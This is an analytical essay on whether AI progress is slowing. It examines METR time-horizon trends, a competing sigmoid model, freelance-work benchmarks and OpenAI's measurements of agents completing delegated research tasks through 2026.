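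Base models also showed little sign of slowing before the supposed peak. In METR's original data, the horizon rose from 9 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 29 minutes for that October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither model used reasoning. The horizon doubled about every 98 days between them, compared with about every 136 days between o1 and GPT-5, which both used reasoning. Some of this difference may come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Even so, these figures don't clearly show the slowdown that reasoning is supposed to have hidden.

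The pretraining losses published in November 2026 confirm that base models improved slowly in 2024 and 2025, as Ge and colleagues supposed, but the much faster gains of 2026 don't fit a sigmoid that passed its inflection point in 2024.

### What the theorem proves

The paper includes a theorem about technologies that multiply one another. It assumes that each follows a logistic curve with the same growth rate and a ceiling of 1, and that their inflection points are evenly spaced. With k technologies, the product goes through three phases:

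- Well before the first inflection point, it grows exponentially, at k times the rate of a single technology.
- Between the first and last inflection points, it keeps growing, but at a falling percentage rate.
- After the last one, it is already at least a quarter of the way to its ceiling, so at most two doublings remain.

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, and the percentage growth of a logistic curve falls from the start, so the sum must fall too. The next table shows this for four technologies with widely spaced inflection points.

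| Moment | Combined growth rate (1 = early rate of one technology) | Doubling time compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Long before the first inflection point | 4 | 1 |
| First inflection point | 3.5 | 1.1 times as long |
| Second | 2.5 | 1.6 times |
| Third | 1.5 | 2.7 times |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 8 times |

A string of overlapping technologies can look roughly exponential for a while, but on the theorem's assumptions its growth rate cannot rise, so its curve on a logarithmic axis would bend downwards throughout. METR's time horizons bent upwards instead, as their doubling time fell from about seven months in the original estimate to about 3.6 months in the latest.

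In the fitted model, reasoning enters as 1 + γ₂ × reasoning, so a base model without any reasoning still has a horizon. The theorem drops the 1, which amounts to assuming that reasoning was already growing exponentially and contributing to the trend in 2019, five years before the first reasoning model. With the 1 included, a new technology adds almost nothing at first, then raises the growth rate when it takes off. The 2024 acceleration therefore contradicts the theorem's simplified model but not the fitted one, and the theorem can't be used to support the fitted model either.

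### Did growth slow after June 2026?

According to the fitted model, reasoning should have reached half its ceiling on 6 June 2026, multiplying the base by 1 + γ₂/2. The multiplier's final value is 1 + γ₂, which is always less than twice as much, so reasoning can add less than one doubling after that date. Base models had reached half their ceiling in November 2024, so they could also add less than one doubling from then on, and most of that should have come before June 2026. The model therefore allows fewer than two doublings of the horizon after June 2026, and probably not much more than one, unless a new technology arrives.

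At METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would have doubled about one and a half times between 6 June and 20 November 2026, and would use up the full two doublings by mid-January 2027. This already makes the model harder to defend. But that estimate describes a trend over a longer period, so it doesn't show that growth was as fast in those months.

Other results from the second half of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a peak in June. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score of the company's best public model rose from 169.9 in June to 179.4 in November, almost ten points in about five months. Reasoning models have typically gained 14 or 15 points a year on Epoch AI's public index. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and, in September, judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. That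 judgment rested mainly on one machine learning task and on information from Anthropic, which could edit METR's summary before publication. Mowshowitz adds that METR's longer study of the company found no strong diminishing returns.

The length of the horizons is less decisive as evidence. Ge and colleagues calculated that their model and METR's exponential would give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026, when their model would begin to flatten. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 3.6 hours gives about 8 hours in mid-April 2026 and 10.5 hours in early July. Both forecasts were probably too low by the spring, since METR put the early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a lower limit of 8.5 hours. But two further doublings from 10.5 hours would allow a ceiling of up to 42 hours, which is above the 27 hours measured in November.

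The single sigmoid failed within weeks, while the two-component model has failed only in part. It underestimated growth before its predicted slowdown, which had not appeared by November, but the ceiling it predicts could still lie ahead.

### A plausible alternative or a rebuttal?

Ge and colleagues were more careful than many people who shared their chart. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are. They acknowledged that their comparison was in-sample, that their own models had more parameters than METR's, and that validating their assumption that technologies multiply one another would still take a great deal of work. They published their code and asked researchers to check later which model had forecast best.

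Their central criticism of METR is also right. An S-curve fitted the data available at the time about as well as an exponential did, so the close exponential fit didn't prove that growth would continue.

The paper's abstract goes further, saying that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods, and its conclusion says that the increase "is not exponential". Evidence that two curves fit equally well supports neither statement. The claim that the inflection point had already passed was also much too firm for a fit to 15 uncertain horizons, and the next published horizon was enough to overturn it.

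The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) replaces the original title, a question, with the firmer *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. A position paper argues for a view and need not report new results. The abstract repeats that the inflection point of METR's "current data" has passed and mentions no new fit, although Claude Opus 4.6 had already far exceeded the old curve. It also calls for more rigorous evaluation and better academic discussion of AI forecasts, and refitting the same curves with 2026 models would have been a good first step.

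### Was reasoning a one-off boost?

The idea behind the two-component model doesn't depend on either fit. Reasoning may have given AI a burst of progress that developers cannot repeat. If so, growth should slow once the burst ends. *METR Time Horizons*, the early-2026 post that predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, makes this argument in terms of computing power.

When o1-preview came out, reinforcement learning used only a small share of training computation, so developers could increase it much faster than total training computation. Suppose the total grows 3.5-fold each year, and the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10% in the first year and to 50% in the second. Computation for reinforcement learning then grows 35-fold and 17.5-fold. In the third year it can grow at most sevenfold, even if developers use all training computation for it, and after that it can grow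 no faster than the total. If progress follows the computation used for reinforcement learning, it should slow in much the same way.

The post mentions a similar argument by Toby Ord, who thinks most recent gains came from letting models use more computation to answer each question. This computation can't keep multiplying indefinitely either, because users pay for every answer.

Horizons would keep growing after a slowdown of this sort, so it would not be a plateau. In the post's forecast, they go back to doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, whereas Ge and colleagues expect them to level off unless there is another breakthrough. By the post's calculation, two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave horizons about ten times as long as two years at the old pace would have. AI would stay about two years ahead of the old trend even if growth then returned to its former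 rate.

Commenters on the post thought they could already see the slowdown in the 80% time horizon. One described stagnation after GPT-4, rapid growth as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. The mid-2025 figures fit this description. According to tdo, the 80% horizon was 20 minutes for o3 and only 25 minutes for GPT-5 four months later. At that rate, the horizon would have taken nearly a year to double.

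The impression did not last, because the 80% horizon reached 3 hours in April 2026. That was nine times the figure for o3 a year earlier, a doubling time of under four months. The change of task set in between accounts for some of the rise, but probably not most of it. The 80% horizon is also a poor independent check. METR explains that it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so improvement on very hard tasks can make the curve less steep and shorten the 80% horizon. One commenter explained the gap between the two measures differently, suspecting that noise had inflated the recent 50% horizons.

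Epoch AI's forecasting test is more direct evidence against a one-off boost, since reasoning models kept improving faster than other models after their initial jump. But this pattern covers about a year and a half, and a boost lasting two or three years would have looked the same over that period.

METR's own estimate of the trend shows no slowdown during 2026. The horizon grew fivefold from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to the best public models a year later, compared with 3.3-fold on the old trend and about tenfold on the recent one. That on its own would suggest growth had begun to slow from its recent pace, but the two measurements come from different tasks, so METR's trend estimate is the better guide.

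Even if reinforcement learning did contribute less in 2026, other sources of progress made up for some of the decline. Pretraining recovered, and METR thinks AI's own help with research explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Ge and colleagues could reply that these are the new breakthroughs their model requires. That may be right, but it makes the model hard to test, because any continued growth can be attributed afterward to another breakthrough. A fair test would have to define beforehand what counts as a breakthrough. It seems doubtful that faster progress in pretraining would qualify, since their model treats that technology as nearly exhausted.

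The competing accounts will be easier to tell apart by the end of 2027. Every row of the table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 except the first, which uses the limit of two doublings after mid-2026.

| Account | 50% time horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|
| Base and reasoning both level off, with no new breakthrough | at most about 42 hours |
| The boost ends and horizons double every seven months | about 90 hours |
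| Horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months | about 270 hours |

These forecasts differ by more than METR's usual error of a factor of two, at least at the extremes. Checking them will require tasks that take people several weeks.

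## Has progress been slower outside coding and mathematics?

The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index both rely heavily on work that a computer can grade, which is also the work that reinforcement learning improves most. Both measures could therefore keep rising while AI improved much more slowly at everything else, so AI completing longer tasks would not by itself settle whether progress has slowed. This version of the slowdown claim is the hardest to refute, because hardly anyone measured other kinds of work repeatedly in 2024 and 2025. AI is clearly worse at many of them, but the few repeated measurements that exist, which begin in late 2025 or 2026, mostly show rapid improvement.

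Epoch AI gave the same caution about its finding that progress had sped up. WeirdML V2, the one measure on which it found no acceleration, is also a programming test, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of work.

### A lower level or a slower rate?

AI can be improving quickly at a kind of work it still does badly, though people often treat evidence of poor performance as evidence of slow progress. Suppose models have a time horizon of 4 hours in one domain, doubling every four months, and a horizon 40 times shorter in another. The table compares what happens if the second horizon also doubles every four months and if it doubles every eight.

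| Time | Leading domain | Lagging domain, same rate | Lagging domain, half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 hours | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| One year later | 32 hours | 48 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Two years later | 256 hours | 6.4 hours | 48 minutes |

At the same rate, the second domain stays 40 times behind, which amounts to a fixed delay of about 21 months. At half the rate, the gap grows to 320 times in two years. If k is the gap and T is the doubling time that both domains share, the delay is

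delay = T × log₂(k)

A single measurement gives only k. At least two comparable measurements are needed to tell whether the lagging domain is also improving more slowly. More are preferable, since one model can be unusually good or bad at a particular kind of task.

### Which records cover 2024 and 2025?

METR wrote in its January 2026 note that time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. Horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software. For visual computer use, in which a model operates programs by looking at the screen, they are 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, partly because models perceive images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a 40- to 100-fold gap would put visual computer use 19 to 24 months behind software, if both improve at the same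 rate.

The comparison comes from METR's July 2025 follow-up study, which found broadly similar rates of improvement in most of the domains it covered, though self-driving cars improved more slowly. This is the best direct evidence that rapid progress was not limited to coding, but the study ended halfway through 2025 and relied on existing benchmarks.

Task length may not be a useful measure of difficulty in every domain. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, and METR's note says it is still unclear why price did not predict success.

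| Kind of work | Period with comparable results | Covers both 2024 and 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained software tasks | 2019 to 2026 | Yes |
| Mathematics | 2024 to 2026 | Yes |
| Graduate-level science questions | 2023 to 2026 | Yes |
| Paid freelance projects | October 2025 to November 2026 | No |
| Designing AI evaluations | about a year, to November 2026 | No |
| Research tasks delegated to agents at OpenAI | March to October 2026 | No |

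All three of the longer records consist of tasks with checkable answers. Only GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, shows clearly slower progress in 2025 than in 2024, even after its scores are converted to log-odds. This is some evidence that progress has been slower outside coding and mathematics, but it comes from one multiple-choice test on which models had little room left to improve.

### How realistic are METR's tasks?

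The criticism also applies within software. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too unlike real work for its chart to mean much. He relies largely on differences that METR had already listed. A computer scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments. No task involves cooperating or competing with another agent, few have tight resource limits or penalties for a single mistake, and the environment usually stays the same unless the model changes it.

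METR scored its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors based on such differences. Witkin points out that no model in the original analysis succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which he thinks should have been the headline result. This is a good argument that success on messier tasks was low, but METR also reported that success had risen at a similar pace on both halves. The models also had time horizons of about an hour at most, so the 30% figure describes AI in early 2025.

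Witkin's other main objection concerns the people whose work METR timed. METR recruited them mostly through its staff's professional networks, with about three people per task by his estimate, and paid them by the hour. Bonuses for speed went only to the fastest person on each task, so most had little reason to hurry. Many also worked outside their speciality.

Such errors would not affect the growth rate if they stretched every time by the same factor, as is commonly argued. Witkin answers that expertise probably matters more on long tasks than on short ones. If so, METR's scale overstates the length of long tasks more, which makes growth look faster than it was. Measured horizons rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling about every five months. In one comparison, METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the contractors.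 If experts were five times as fast on the longest tasks and no faster on the shortest, the doubling time would be nearly eight months. If they were 18 times as fast on the longest tasks, it would be about 14 months.

This would be a serious correction to the rate, but it would not produce a plateau, and other errors work in the opposite direction. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Witkin cites this as proof that the times are inflated. But this overhead inflates short tasks most, so removing it would shorten the early models' horizons and make growth look faster. ErnestScribbler raises the reverse of Witkin's problem, worrying that stronger people worked on the harder tasks. Nobody has yet measured the net effect of these errors.

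Witkin also calculates that almost two thirds of the longer tasks in the original suite may have leaked into training data in some form. He matched 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks to METR's records and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. METR later found that most models did about equally well on public and private tasks, so leakage is unlikely to have distorted the results much.

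Witkin's conclusion that the chart "cannot be saved" goes too far. One reader responded that the useful question is how much the chart should change our views, and asked critics to predict where the trend would not carry over. Another thought the exact number of minutes barely mattered if the growth really is exponential. Witkin's case is strongest against people who think a five-hour horizon means a model can replace an engineer for five hours.

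### Tasks that require judgment

Even among software projects, an agent's success depends a good deal on how easily it can check its own progress. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists reimplementing existing programs, finding security flaws and optimizing code as kinds of work where checking is easy. Agents completed projects of these kinds that would take human experts days or weeks. On such projects, an agent can try something, see whether it worked and try again thousands of times, but it has no such feedback when deciding which question is worth studying.

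METR's tests in 2026 showed this contrast repeatedly. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that had defeated every public model tested before. It occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. By September, METR (2026) was testing Claude Mythos 5.1 on two tasks of this broader kind. One, Sunlight, requires open-ended research and a written report, and the other tests conceptual reasoning.

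The November update by Kinniment and colleagues also included judgment tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

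The same update contains the only evidence about change over time. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Yet none of the designs was useful, so the bar may have been a minimum standard of competence that a design could meet without being worth using.

The two ratings show improvement but not its speed, because the distance between "clearly below" and "borderline above" is not measured in any unit. There is also no earlier pair of ratings to compare them with. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised by the poor results. He welcomed the more creative tests but wanted much more work before drawing conclusions.

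Human scoring is expensive, so tests that rely on it tend to have few tasks. Judges' standards can also rise as they see better work, so a model could improve steadily and keep getting the same verdict. To rule this out, METR would need to have the same people rate old and new designs together, without knowing which model produced them.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is the best available measure of progress on work that no program can grade. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including design, architecture and video work. Human judges compare each result with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

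*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark on which the best agent scored only 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

| Model | Score | Odds of matching the professional | Log-odds |
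|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent of October 2025 | 2.5% | 1 to 39 | −3.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% | about 1 to 4 | −1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 7 to 10 | −0.4 |

The gain of 3.3 in log-odds on the freelance projects took 13 months. The best score on GPQA Diamond rose by 2.4 in 2024, its fastest year. The two tests may have different slopes, so equal gains may not mean equal improvements in ability, but progress on the freelance projects was not slow. The gain would still be 2.3 if the series ended at GPT-6 Astra.

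The last step warrants some caution because Anthropic's model scored almost twice as high as the next two, and did so at a high effort setting. Near zero, a few percentage points also correspond to a large change in log-odds, so luck on a handful of projects in 2025 could noticeably alter the total. Even with these uncertainties, a rise from 2.5% to 21% or more is not stagnation.

These results seriously weaken the claim that AI improves only where a computer can check the answer. They don't show whether freelance work improved slowly in 2024 and most of 2025, because the index did not exist yet. The starting score of 2.5% could have followed either years of near-stagnation or steady progress that still left models far from a professional standard. Most of the models' work still falls short of that standard in 2026.

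### What OpenAI measured

In 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on how their own researchers use AI. The most detailed are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed delegated research tasks without human intervention.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
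|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The gains are large, but researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. The Rundown AI notes that better models and better choices of task could both explain the trend. Researchers who learned which tasks suit an agent would see more success even if the models had not improved. If they started handing over messier problems, though, the figures would understate the improvement.

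OpenAI's tasks also differ from METR's in ways that should make horizons shorter. They are real work that employees delegate, and may depend on a huge private codebase or on instructions that leave half of the problem unstated, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained and have a fixed test of success. The human times at OpenAI are presumably estimates, since nobody normally times a person doing work that an agent has already finished. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on the easier, more verifiable ones in METR's original suite.

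The importance of clear instructions may also explain an apparent conflict between two of OpenAI's statements. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were completing only about a third of delegated tasks that take four to eight hours. Both can be true if the typical delegated task is not well defined.

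### Naam's comparison

Naam uses the figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that influential charts badly overstate what AI can do. He converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the time horizon the model should have on METR's tasks, then divides that by the horizon the company observed in its own work. At 80% success, this gives ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. For the forecasts in *AI 2027*, the ratios are 111 and 114.

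Naam also compares the companies with the whole frontier as of 1 September 2026, for which the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The larger ratios are not a fair test of METR's measurements, because the extrapolation for September was several times too high even for METR's own kind of task. Kinniment and colleagues found a *50%* horizon of up to 27 hours in November. METR's 80% horizons have typically been four to six times shorter, which would mean roughly five to seven hours. Multiplying OpenAI's 12-minute horizon by the model-matched ratio of 33 gives 6.6 hours, which fits METR's results much better than the extrapolation does.

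Different ways of timing people could account for much of the remaining 33-fold gap. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own researchers would need, and those researchers outpace contractors as much as METR's engineers did, 12 minutes of their time might equal one to three and a half hours of a contractor's. That would leave a gap of about two to seven times, which messier tasks could plausibly explain.

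Impossible tasks could shorten the companies' horizons further. Naam lists this objection among the responses to his essay. Real work includes bugs that nobody can reproduce and experiments that cannot succeed. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 1 in METR's formula, this alone cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter of its length.

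These differences concern the level, but Naam's stronger claim is about the rate, that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly from June to October. The published success rates allow a rough check of that claim. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two task-length ranges are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A logistic curve through the two success rates for each month gives the following horizons.

| Estimated horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
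|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October figure for 80% success is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios, which suggests that the calculation is reasonable. The 80% horizon also barely grew in seven months, which supports his finding. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. On METR's latest trend, it would have grown nearly fourfold over the same period, so delegated research improved more slowly than METR's tasks, though the gap is much smaller than at 80% success.

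The two horizons diverge because success rose faster on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which made the curve less steep, an effect METR had warned about. A fixed share of impossible or badly described tasks would have a similar effect. The 80% horizon is also extrapolated here from tasks lasting hours to tasks lasting minutes. Seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, cannot establish a long-run rate, but they give Naam's side the best quantitative evidence so far of slower progress on messy work.

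### Where agents still fail in research

OpenAI's results include a weakness in coding itself. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models), even though programming is the skill on which models have had the most training. Familiarity with a large, unusual system may matter more than whether a task involves code.

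OpenAI's researchers complained about agents' judgment and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI, but they still valued the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, eleven times as much as before, though running time doesn't measure useful results.

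The other companies' findings differ. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings came from Claude itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components were becoming automated. Agents can take over more individual tasks without speeding up the whole process much if people still have to choose the problems and judge the results.

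The interviews at OpenAI contain one hint that judgment is improving too. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. These are recollections about two models, not a measured trend. Pretraining ideas are also easier to test than most, because an experiment shows whether the loss went down.
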